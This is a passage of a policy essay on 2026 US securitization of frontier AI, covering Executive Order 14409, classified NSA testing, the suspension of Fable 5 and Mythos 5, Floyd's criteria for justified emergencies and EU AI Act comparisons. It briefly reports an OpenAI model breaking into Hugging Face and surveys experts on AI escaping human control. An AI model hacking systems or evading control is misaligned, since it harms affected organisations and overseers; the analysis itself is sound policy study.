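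Advocates got more on testing. The administration had spent its first year "systematically dismantling" Biden's safety efforts, in the words of Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026), so even a voluntary testing programme was a considerable change. Some people in the discussions wanted to make testing mandatory, but Sacks secured a voluntary scheme with a shorter period of early access, according to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026). Kevin Hassett, who directs the National Economic Council, had gone further than many advocates, wanting companies to prove a model safe before releasing it, as drugmakers must with a new drug.

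But leading companies were already letting CAISI test their models. The order's own test covers only hacking, so it does not address fears that AI will escape human control.

The order told the government's personnel office to expand a hiring route for cybersecurity specialists within 60 days. But *Inside the White House's AI power center* (Axios, 2026) reports that Sriram Krishnan, one of the main architects of the administration's AI policy, and Thomas Lind, head of policy for the National Cyber Director, planned to leave. Advocates had wanted more than CAISI, a small centre without a permanent director. In July, *The Next Mythos Moments* (Leicht and Phillips-Robins, 2026) still described it as the government's deepest source of AI expertise, which most other agencies sorely lacked.

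The delays to Fable 5, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 look most like what advocates had asked for, but officials had mixed motives. When the White House reportedly stopped Anthropic from giving more firms access to the first Mythos model, officials cited a shortage of computing power as an important reason. The delays also applied only to release, so a company could keep using an unreleased model itself, for example to help build the next one. Leicht and Phillips-Robins think some of the most serious future risks may arise from this internal use.

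### What the security route cost

Advocates have spent years trying to make companies more open about dangers they find in their models, but the government's response may discourage companies from reporting them. Anthropic announced what Mythos could do and soon faced export controls. Leicht and Phillips-Robins worry that an executive whose next model shows dangerous biological abilities might now hesitate to tell officials.

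Outside experts may also lose access to decisions. In *Locked Down*, Leicht imagines people going to the White House to discuss a future model's risks and finding everyone in the Situation Room. After OpenAI's model broke into Hugging Face, two independent groups, Redwood Research and METR, got the job of examining what had gone wrong. Leicht says many people concerned about safety would have felt much worse if an intelligence agency had done it.

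Cooperation with allies could suffer too. While officials were still considering 90 days of early access, a technology industry source asked whether companies could share a model with allied governments during that period so that those governments could run their own safety tests. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner 2026) still listed whether companies could share models with foreign governments among the questions that the unpublished framework left open. If the framework prevents such sharing, Britain's institute could find it harder to test American models before release.

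The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) warns that efforts to keep advanced models away from criminals will take money and attention from repairing vulnerable computer systems. The order partly addresses this by creating a clearinghouse for finding and fixing software flaws.

In one case, treating AI as a security matter opened the way to talks with China, the main rival, which was a better result for advocates than the theory might suggest. The administration had put those talks on hold while it settled its domestic policy. With the order signed, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent could begin exploring a similar framework with China, a person familiar with the matter told WIRED (*This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order*).

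### The charge of co-option

Advocates usually ask whether security officials will adopt their goals, but Khlaaf and West (2025) argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that advocates' influence has also done harm. Both work at the AI Now Institute, which is critical of the AI industry. They say AI companies and safety organisations have used an alleged arms race and speculative existential risks to decide how much danger the public must accept. They think democratic institutions should make that decision.

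They contrast this with the work of Chauncey Starr, an engineer on the Manhattan Project who later helped found the formal analysis of technological risk. Starr separated the engineers' job of estimating how likely a system is to kill people from society's job of deciding how much of that risk to tolerate. For nuclear power he suggested an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the risk people accept in daily life. Engineers can test a design against such a number. The strictest level of a scale now used in safety engineering allows a protective system to fail at most once in every 10,000 times it is needed.

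Khlaaf and West accuse AI developers of "safety revisionism", keeping the vocabulary of safety engineering while dropping its methods. In engineering, a safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a specific use in a specific setting. AI companies have used the term for arguments that a model will not cause a "large-scale catastrophe", without saying what counts as one or how small the chance has to be. Red-teaming used to mean staging an attack on an organisation to test its defences, but AI developers use the term for trying to get harmful answers out of a model.

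The change matters most when armed forces buy the models. An officer who reads that a model has a safety case may wrongly assume that it meets military standards. Aviation authorities approve a particular aircraft design against requirements for its use. Khlaaf and West think a general test of a language model, by contrast, shows little about whether it can safely help select targets. They also warn that commercial models give enemies new ways to tamper with military systems. In the Copenhagen School's terms, the engineering standards are the ordinary rules, and rivalry with China is the reason for setting them aside.

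Later events support part of this. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026, *AI and the Future of National Security*). Alignment is the AI safety term for the effort to make AI systems follow human intentions. In its memorandum of June 2026, the White House told the Pentagon to rewrite its policy on autonomous weapons and adopt frontier models faster.

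It is harder to show that safety advocates caused any of this. In that sentence, the Pentagon acknowledged their main worry and overruled it. Khlaaf and West rely heavily on companies' published safety frameworks, which show how developers use words but not why the military buys their products. They also group companies that sell to the military with nonprofits that don't, though their charge is much stronger against the companies.

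Advocates can reply that the armed forces wanted AI anyway. *Some Comments on Recent AI Safety Developments* describes both pressure from the Biden administration to expand military uses and the companies' own offers. The post also notes that Ivanka Trump had publicly praised Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, so at least one text from the safety world, which called for winning an AI race, reached people close to power.

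Many advocates also reject the idea that competition with China requires lower standards. Scott Alexander argues in *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, on Astral Codex Ten, that safety rules would not decide the contest. He thinks better algorithms give neither country a lasting advantage, because the other soon copies or steals them. He thinks China is most likely to pull ahead in applying AI, for example in manufacturing. In his view, rules on testing frontier models would hardly affect how algorithms spread or how AI is applied.

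There is also a technical reply, which is that traditional methods begin with a known use, whereas a general model has thousands of uses, including some its makers never intended. An engineer could certify a model for sorting supply requests without learning that it can also hack into a bank's computers. Khlaaf and West accept that capability evaluations may be useful, but deny that they can replace tests of how reliably a model does a particular job. A military buyer needs both kinds of test, and advocates have little reason to disagree.

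Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon complicates the charge further. Anthropic, the company most associated with AI safety, sold its models to the military, which fits the idea of co-option, but it also refused to drop its limits on how the military could use them. Within a few months, members of Congress introduced several bills to turn such limits into law. Concern about AI safety has therefore slowed some military uses and perhaps encouraged others.

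### What security practitioners believe

The tactical case assumes that security professionals can come to share advocates' fears. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues tested something close to this assumption in a survey for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, with support from Tegmark's Future of Life Institute. They sent 350 invitations and received 111 completed surveys between 30 April and 15 July 2026. Of the respondents, 87% were serving or had served in the US government, with a median of ten years' experience. They included retired generals, former assistant secretaries and intelligence officials.

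| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Top-three threats from AI to US national security | Misuse by adversaries 72%, automated disinformation 51%, people gradually ceding control to AI 39% |
| Chance that AI operates outside human control within ten years | Median 33%; the middle half of answers ran from 15% to 75% |
| Share who put that chance at 10% or more | 87% |
| Share who gave a global catastrophe caused by AI by 2050 a chance of 10% or more | About one in four |
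| Will AI raise the risk of escalation between the US and China? | 54% said yes |
| Must a human make any decision to use nuclear weapons? | 96% said yes |

These practitioners take loss of control much more seriously than one would expect from the text of Executive Order 14409. They still worry more about enemies using AI than about AI itself, which is unsurprising given that their careers have focused on enemies. Most of them put the chance of a global catastrophe below 10%, so many must think that AI could escape human control without causing one.

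Of the respondents who answered both questions, 61% put the risk of catastrophe "at or above" the level they considered acceptable. The report's discussion says that most respondents think the risk already exceeds their limit, but the published figure doesn't establish that, because it includes anyone whose two answers were equal, such as someone who estimated a 1% risk and was willing to accept 1%.

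The sample probably leans towards people who already worry about AI. The researchers recruited through professional networks and participants' referrals, and they acknowledge that this may favour people interested in AI risk. A larger sample doesn't correct for who was invited, although retired general Jack Shanahan and the institute's chief executive, Philip Reiner, write in the foreword that the sample size was meant to avoid bias in either direction. The funder's interest in the results is another reason for caution, though the researchers published their methods and limitations in detail.

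The respondents also don't quite match the officials who decided what to do about Mythos in 2026. Only a few officials made that decision, and the 87% includes former as well as serving officials. The survey began after Anthropic had announced Mythos and ended the day before Hugging Face disclosed its break-in. Without an earlier survey of the same people, nobody can tell whether advocates or Mythos made them worried, or whether they had already been worried for years.

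### What caused the shift in 2026

The capability of Mythos is the possible cause with the best evidence. Companies with early access warned that the model could undermine the security of critical infrastructure. Leicht reports that Bessent became involved because of small banks' fears. Axios reports that Bessent's concerns about the financial sector persuaded Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, who does not usually handle AI policy. WIRED found that after Trump cancelled the signing in May, Wiles and Bessent worked with National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross to revive the order.

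The order fits this account because it deals with hacking and puts the Treasury in charge of the clearinghouse for software flaws. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* links the Treasury's role to concern for the financial sector and to Bessent's efforts. Even Sacks conceded that the hacking risks were "more on the real side".

Most of these accounts come from anonymous officials, who may exaggerate their own side's role. The Daily Beast's *Rift Emerges Inside White House Over AI Regulation* cites an official as saying that the administration had been developing the order for months before Trump shelved it on 21 May. Anthropic didn't announce Mythos until April, so work on the order may have started earlier, in which case Mythos only sped it up. Mythos also can't explain why governments replaced the word "safety" in their institutes' names in 2025.

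There is little direct evidence that safety advocates had influence. Axios, WIRED and Leicht do not name a safety organisation among those who persuaded Bessent or Wiles. Opponents of the order did link it to the safety movement. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) attributes the remark that the order was "just something doomers wanted" to an unnamed source, though other reports attribute it to Sacks. The remark suggests that being linked to advocates hurt the order, but it doesn't show that they had influence. In *Cyber Lack of Security and AI Governance*, the safety commentator Zvi described an administration "dragged, kicking and screaming" towards oversight, which credits events more than persuasion.

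Advocates probably had more influence indirectly. According to Lawfare, they had lobbied for testing before release when the administration still saw it as an obstacle to American dominance. When officials suddenly wanted a policy, the idea was familiar and a testing centre already existed. Advocates' ideas also shaped Anthropic, and therefore its cautious handling of Mythos, so advocacy and Mythos are not fully separate causes. A company less interested in safety might have released something similar without a warning, and the government might have learned about it from an attack.

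Rivalry with China explains the form of the policy better than its timing. The rivalry had been intense for years, so it can't by itself explain a change in the spring of 2026. It also gave people reasons both to oppose and to support tighter control. Sacks warned Trump that a voluntary review could turn into licensing and give China the lead, according to Lawfare. Other officials wanted tighter control to keep advanced AI out of Chinese hands. Sacks's argument helped to stop the May draft and weaken the June version. The concern about Chinese access may have made export controls seem a natural tool against Fable 5.

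The administration's quarrel with Anthropic began before Mythos and is most useful in explaining the directive of 12 June. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had publicly expressed disdain for the company. TechCentral.ie (2026), summarizing reporting by Politico, places him and his deputy, Emil Michael, in the White House camp that wanted tighter restrictions. Leicht and Phillips-Robins suspect that passing the government's informal review depended at least as much on good relations with officials as on safety.

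But Hegseth did not sign the letter, and Bessent, who received Amazon's complaint about Fable 5, had a reputation as the more reasonable official. Wiles had helped reopen communication with Anthropic, which publicly welcomed the executive order. The government also held back OpenAI's model, though by request rather than legal order. The quarrel may better explain why the government treated the two companies differently than why it restricted models at all.

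Several records could help show which of these explanations is right. Drafts of the order from before April would show whether testing was already planned and whether hacking was the order's main subject. Bessent's correspondence with banks and Amazon would show what he learned and when. A written CAISI assessment of Fable 5 from before 12 June would strengthen the case for a technical motive, while evidence that officials wrote about punishing Anthropic would strengthen the case that the quarrel was the motive.

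Future cases could also help. If a company on good terms with the White House releases a model with a weakness like the one Amazon reported, and Commerce sends that company the same letter, the quarrel with Anthropic mattered less than it now appears. A model with dangerous biological abilities would test the influence of advocates, who have warned about that danger for years. If officials act before banks, hospitals or other powerful industries complain, advocates' arguments probably reached them. If officials wait for complaints, the industries that feel threatened probably have more influence than advocates do.

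## When security treatment is justified and how it can be limited

Most people who distrust emergency powers would still accept them against a deadly, fast-spreading disease. In a 2011 article, Rita Floyd, a security scholar at the University of Birmingham, proposed three conditions that make such cases acceptable: the threat is real, the thing under threat deserves protection, and the response suits the threat. Her book *The Morality of Security* (2019) expands these into a longer list modelled on the just war tradition, which concerns when a country may go to war and how it may fight.

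### Floyd's criteria

The theory covers measures that most reasonable people would reject in normal times, mainly because of the harm they do. Floyd, in *Symposium introduction*, which opens a published debate with four critics of the book, gives five criteria for starting them:

1. A real danger threatens the survival or essential character of a political or social order, an ecosystem, a species or individual people, and it is sufficiently likely to happen.
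2. The thing under threat deserves protection. A state qualifies if it meets its people's basic needs and respects those of outsiders.
3. Those who declare the emergency sincerely intend to protect what they say they are protecting.
4. They expect the measures to do more good than harm, and the only good that counts is averting this threat.
5. The measures have a better chance of averting it than less harmful alternatives do.

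During an emergency, officials must direct their measures only at the threat, do as little harm as they can and respect certain basic rights. Once the threat has gone, they must end the measures, preferably with a public announcement, and repair the damage so that the emergency doesn't start again. If the emergency was unjustified from the start, they must end it immediately.

The first two criteria make up just cause, which Floyd (2019), in *Just Initiation of Securitization*, treats as the most important principle. Without just cause, sincerity and careful planning cannot justify securitization. Floyd admits that perhaps no actual case has met the whole standard.

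A government that meets all five criteria may act but doesn't have to. Floyd thinks it acquires a duty only when ordinary politics has already failed to deal with the threat. Some AI safety advocates could claim that this duty exists now, because they believe that AI may kill everyone and that legislatures won't act in time. They would first have to show that the danger is real and likely enough, and their opponents deny that it is.

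### Two measures from 2026

The criteria lead to different conclusions about the classified hacking tests under Executive Order 14409 and the June directive that took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline.

| Criterion | Classified testing before release | Suspension of the two models |
|---|---|---|
| Real existential threat | Plausible, and testing helps to find out | Doubtful if weaker models could do the same |
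| Something worth protecting | Yes, if it is people's basic services | Yes, if it is people's basic services |
| Sincere intention | Probably, though the NSA also wants the models for itself | Disputed |
| More good than harm | Probably | Doubtful |
| Better chance than milder measures | Unproven | Depends on whether Anthropic refused to cooperate |
| An end to the measures | No end date | Ended after 18 days, with conditions |

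Testing fits the first criterion awkwardly, because Floyd requires a real threat before the measures begin, but officials test a model partly to find out whether it is one. Testing is also mild, since developers can decline it and few people would object to a safety examination in normal times. Paul Roe, a critic in Floyd's symposium, distinguishes eliminating a threat from managing it, and testing is a way of managing one. Floyd accepts that managing threats needs its own moral principles, and expects these to put more weight on fair procedure and the audience's consent. By that standard, the testing programme's secrecy needs more justification than the testing itself.

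The suspension is closer to what Floyd had in mind. It required a real threat, in this case the extra danger from these two models, and Anthropic's tests of weaker models suggested that there was little. More than a hundred cybersecurity leaders made the same point in an open letter, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026). If they are right, the suspension had no just cause. The government may have known that the same method unlocked something worse than Amazon's examples, which Anthropic's comparison would have missed, but it has published no evidence of this.

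On the second criterion, both measures look acceptable as long as the government is protecting services people need. The executive order mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. It also mentions "global AI dominance", but a lead over other countries doesn't qualify on its own. Aschenbrenner would answer that losing the lead would put everything else in danger, so readers' verdicts will depend on whether they accept his forecast.

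The government's intentions are harder to judge. The Atlantic Council reports that an unnamed White House official described the export controls to Politico as "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us". In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Rasser (2026) thinks an objective observer could reasonably conclude that personal animosity was a factor. After all, a senior Pentagon official had called Anthropic's chief executive a liar with "a god-complex". But officials who dislike a company can still sincerely fear its product. A record of what officials asked for in those hours and what Anthropic refused would help settle the matter.

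The NSA's motives are mixed in another way. Defense One reported that the agency's deputy director wants access to "all the models", which would include models that aren't dangerous. If the agency used the testing programme to collect models for its own work, it would break Floyd's rule that security measures should address only the threat.

Under the fourth criterion, the promises of cooperation that the government got from Anthropic count only if they reduce the danger. Any such benefit has to be weighed against the harm to customers, all of whom lost the models. Rasser reports that one customer, Legion LegalTech, told a court that the loss was eroding its viability as a business. Some organisations had been using Mythos 5 to find flaws in their own systems, so the suspension may have delayed repairs.

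Testing costs much less, although it creates another place where a spy could steal a model. The unpublished framework includes measures to limit that risk. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that officials would keep models in high-security environments, with detailed logs of who uses them.

The milder alternative to the suspension was to have Anthropic repair the safeguards while the model stayed on sale, perhaps with closer monitoring. Floyd judges the chances of success by the evidence available at the time, so a reasonable but mistaken belief that Anthropic wouldn't cooperate could satisfy the fifth criterion. The alternative to classified testing is the work CAISI was already doing. NSA hackers may well find more than CAISI's examiners, but the framework leaves out open models, which attackers can use instead. RUSI notes that some of these models are approaching the best systems in tests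 of hacking ability.

The suspension ended. According to the Atlantic Council, however, Mythos 5 stayed restricted to approved American organisations, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in the letter lifting the suspension that Anthropic had agreed to coordinate with the government on future models. The executive order has no expiry date.

On the public evidence, the suspension fails the first criterion, and only evidence the government hasn't released could change that. The testing programme could pass most of the criteria if officials published its rules. Floyd's list doesn't require legitimate authority, which mattered a great deal in June, because she wants the theory to cover groups other than states. She expects legislatures to grant emergency powers, but an official with good evidence and good intentions could meet all five criteria with an order that no law allows.

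### Would the criteria restrain anyone?

Wæver would probably doubt it. In a passage that Floyd quotes, he lists "the empowerment of a smaller elite" among the inevitable negative effects of any securitization. If he is right, even a justified securitization has this effect, and the people who judge whether the criteria are met gain power by deciding that they are.

The criminologist Ian Loader, another critic in the symposium, raises two practical doubts. Officials often deny that they are securitizing anything, so they can say that the criteria don't apply to them. Floyd's questions also take time to answer, but declaring an emergency implies that there is no time. Both doubts apply to the June 2026 decision. Lutnick did not claim in his letter that the country's survival was at stake, and Rasser describes the decision as the end of a 24-hour scramble.

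Floyd concedes that securitization, unlike war, has no clear-cut meaning. On timing, she points out that in Britain a fortnight passed between Boris Johnson first telling people with Covid-19 symptoms to stay at home and the lockdown taking legal effect. She also compares her criteria with the rules of war. Governments break those rules but usually try to justify their actions under them, which gives critics a standard to hold them to. She hopes journalists and voters will come to use her criteria in the same way.

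That hope depends on people knowing the facts. British voters could argue about the lockdown because they knew about the virus, but the government has not published its evidence for the June directive. Even with the facts, people may disagree about the threat. Rataj argues in a master's thesis that Floyd's theory depends on identifying real threats, although judgements about capabilities and intentions are highly uncertain. Frontier models' capabilities also change every few months. The criteria are therefore more useful for reviewing a decision afterwards than for restraining the person making it, and somebody outside the government has to be able to do that review. Floyd asks whether such moral principles should become law, enforced by courts.

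### Two routes to the same model

The European Union has written part of such a law in its AI Act, which, like the American executive order, lets officials examine a company's model. The EU's enforcement powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026, according to Enterprise DNA (2026), a data-training company.

Under Article 91 of the Act, the European Commission can require a developer to hand over documents and information. Under Article 92, the Commission's AI Office can evaluate the model itself if these are not enough to show whether the developer is complying, or to investigate a risk to the EU as a whole. The Commission can appoint independent experts to do the evaluation. When it requests access to the model, it must state its legal basis, its reasons, a deadline and the fines for refusing.

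| | US executive order | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The NSA director, after consulting other officials | The Commission, mainly through its AI Office |
| What is public | The order, but not the test, the threshold or the framework | The powers, the conditions for using them and the fines, but not necessarily the results |
| Who can appeal | Nobody has a right to, though a company can decline to take part | The company, in the EU's courts |
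| When it ends | Access lasts up to 30 days before release to partners, but the programme has no end date | Each request has a deadline, and the powers last until legislators change them |

The American column is uncertain because the framework is not public. A White House official said of such documents that being unclassified doesn't mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone", according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Axios also reports that the framework defines a covered model as a closed one with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either phrase. Various officials are supposed to take part in the review, but the order gives the NSA director the final decision.

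A European company that receives an unreasonable request can compare it with the published conditions and complain to a judge. An American company can refuse to take part, but it can't look up what the government may ask of it or what will happen if it says no.

The European system also has weaknesses. RUSI points out that the code of practice accompanying the Act asks developers to give outside evaluators "appropriate access" without defining it. Developers are also reluctant to open their models to the AI Office because it is a regulator, and showing it a dangerous result may give it grounds for a fine. The NSA can't fine anyone, so in theory companies could be more open with it. But the export office has told Congress that it has "tools" for uncooperative companies, which gives companies a similar reason for caution in Washington.

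The European rules have other weaknesses. They mainly cover models that companies offer in Europe, and they don't routinely let officials examine a model in the weeks before release. An appeal may come too late to matter, because EU court cases often take years and a frontier model is out of date within months. The powers are so new that nobody knows how the AI Office will use them, and it could publish very little about what it finds. But none of these weaknesses comes from publishing the rules.

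### Proposed limits and their problems

The Atlantic Council wants the government to classify only some technical details and to publish its criteria for restricting a model, including which abilities trigger a review and how serious a flaw must be to count as a national-security emergency instead of a bug to patch. The main objection is that written criteria soon go out of date. Officials drafting them in early 2026 would not have known about Mythos, so they would probably have included a vague clause for unforeseen dangers. A later official could stretch that clause, much as Commerce stretched its rule on military intelligence, but outsiders could at least see it happening.

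Some testing of dangerous AI abilities is already public. In October 2026 the company Scale published DualChem, a benchmark for assessing the chemistry risks of AI models, through a partnership with the US testing centre, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). The centre itself was still not publishing reports.

A second proposal is to give companies notice and a way to appeal. The danger is that attackers can keep using a flaw while officials wait. Rasser would allow a 72-hour emergency review, followed by a temporary order and a written decision within 30 days. He argues that three days is enough, even for a frontier model, because reviewers would only have to check one specific claim against results they already had from routine testing. This is reasonable for a claim like Amazon's, but only if the reviewers have tested the model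 before. The review would also leave a dangerous model on sale for three days if the claim is true. An order that took effect immediately and lapsed unless the review supported it would avoid this delay, but false alarms would cut off customers.

Rasser also wants responses to match the severity of the risk. A narrow weakness would lead to a patch and monitoring, a moderate risk to restricted access, and only an acute threat to an emergency order. In June, officials behaved as if they had to choose between doing nothing and removing the models.

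Courts could review restrictions even if the developer doesn't sue. On 23 June, Legion LegalTech argued that the June directive "exceeds every source of statutory authority on which it could conceivably rest". Its suit relied partly on the major questions doctrine, under which an agency needs clear permission from Congress for decisions of great economic or political importance. Commerce lifted the controls a week later. Judges are slow, tend to defer to officials on security and may not understand a dispute about a model's safeguards. But they don't need technical knowledge to check whether an official had the legal power, gave a written reason and met the deadline.

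The Center for American Progress would also let Congress override a restriction, but that would be hard in practice. Since a 1983 Supreme Court decision, Congress can generally cancel an executive action only by passing a measure that the president can veto.

Unclassified summaries would help people who can't see the evidence. The Atlantic Council proposes that officials produce a written finding of broad, continuing harm before they suspend a model, and send it to the commerce and intelligence committees of both chambers within 48 hours. Rasser would also require unclassified findings. But the officials who made the decision would also write the summary and could leave out whatever embarrassed them, so committee staff would need to compare it with the classified version. ABC News reported that the White House informally supervised CAISI, which makes political pressure a realistic worry.

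Independent evaluators with security clearances could check the technical work. The Federation of American Scientists concedes that this takes extra time and money but considers it manageable because the research centres it has in mind already have Defense Department contracts and secure facilities. Those contracts also tie the centres to the government, and RUSI observes that other outside evaluators have begun to lean towards national-security agencies while developing their methods. Rasser suggests accrediting several competing evaluators, which would help if the government could not choose the one most likely to agree with it.

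Rasser's main proposal is an agency that Congress would create by law, with CAISI as its technical core. Its leaders would serve fixed, staggered terms, and its money would come from Congress instead of company fees. He cites an estimate that a properly equipped CAISI would cost about $84 million a year, compared with roughly $30 million in total since 2024. Critics expect companies or politicians to capture such an agency. Rasser answers that the events of June already looked like capture, because one company's private report to a cabinet secretary led to the removal of another company's product.

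That answer shows that the present arrangement is bad, but a new agency could be worse. Rasser's version of the agency would review every frontier model for 30 days before release, so whoever captured it would control far more than officials did in June. Fixed terms may also offer less protection than they seem to, since Supreme Court decisions since 2020 have made it easier for presidents to dismiss agency heads. The Atlantic Council would divide the power instead. CAISI would examine models but couldn't restrict them, and the export office could restrict a model only after a written CAISI finding. The Council also warns that companies may stop sharing information if it can be used against them, so it advises against basing review thresholds on what they volunteer.

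Governments could also keep less research secret. *Private Capabilities, Public Alignment*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, proposes that governments publish their methods for keeping AI under human control while withholding the methods that make it more powerful. If an American agency found a better way to detect deceptive answers, for example, publishing it would make Chinese systems safer too, and Americans would benefit because an uncontrolled Chinese system could harm them.

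But the two kinds of method overlap. Developers train models on people's ratings of their answers, which makes the models both better behaved and more useful. The essay acknowledges this and suggests removing sensitive details where possible and otherwise accepting a small loss. This is sensible but contradicts its claim that publication "costs nothing strategically". Officials who think a small lead could decide a war will not accept even a small loss. The proposal has the best chance with tools such as tests for deception, which do little to make a model more capable.

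### Ending an emergency

Temporary powers tend to last, so many proposals include an expiry date. The Atlantic Council proposes ending emergency orders after 30 days unless the government renews them with new evidence. The usual objection is that renewal becomes a formality, and American history offers a lot of evidence for this. Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, an emergency lapses unless the president renews it each year, and presidents have renewed the one Jimmy Carter declared over Iran in 1979 for more than four decades.

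The Patriot Act, which Congress passed after the attacks of September 2001, had a more mixed history. Sixteen of its surveillance provisions were due to expire at the end of 2005, but Congress made fourteen of them permanent. It renewed another several times while the NSA was secretly using it to collect Americans' phone records in bulk. Edward Snowden revealed the programme in 2013. Congress ended the bulk collection two years later and let the provision lapse in 2020. The deadlines did little until legislators and voters knew how the provision was being used. An expiry date on a secret AI programme could be just as weak.

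Governments have rolled back other measures more fully. Most of Britain's Coronavirus Act expired after two years. The lockdowns had affected nearly everyone, so the pressure to end them was strong. Encryption is the closest precedent for AI. In the early 1990s the US government controlled exports of strong encryption as if it were a weapon, but by 2000 it had dropped most of the restrictions. Software companies were losing sales to foreign competitors, and court cases such as Daniel Bernstein's had put the rules in doubt. AI companies could apply similar pressure, but those that benefit from early access and good relations with officials have less reason to.

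Fiona de Londras, a legal scholar who also took part in Floyd's symposium, argues that governments can't easily dismantle counterterrorism because too many institutions and budgets now depend on it. Floyd replies that dismantling it is difficult but not impossible. She suggests moving the agencies on to another real threat, though she doubts whether that would be morally justified. Agencies looking for a new threat might well choose AI.

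Desecuritizing frontier AI is also difficult. Floyd requires governments to end a justified emergency once they have neutralised the threat. Commerce could do that with Fable 5 because Anthropic repaired the particular weakness. But nobody can neutralise the ability of AI models to find software flaws, and the next models will probably be better at it, so the emergency will never end if officials wait for the danger to pass.

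Officials can return the decisions to ordinary politics while the danger continues. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells describe ordinary politics as the setting where people can trade one good off against another. For frontier models, a bank could argue for a longer delay and a start-up for a shorter one, and legislators could decide between them. For that to happen, the administration would have to publish the framework and let CAISI report its findings. Congress would have to decide whether export law covers the use of a model on an American server, and the Pentagon would have to stop treating contract disputes as threats to the supply chain. The NSA could keep testing models throughout.

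Floyd also asks governments to repair the damage that their emergency measures have done. In 1988, for example, Congress apologised to the surviving Japanese Americans whom the government had interned during the Second World War, and gave them $20,000 each. She thinks milder measures need less repair. For the 18 days in June, a public account of the evidence might be enough, along with compensation for customers if the evidence turned out to be poor.
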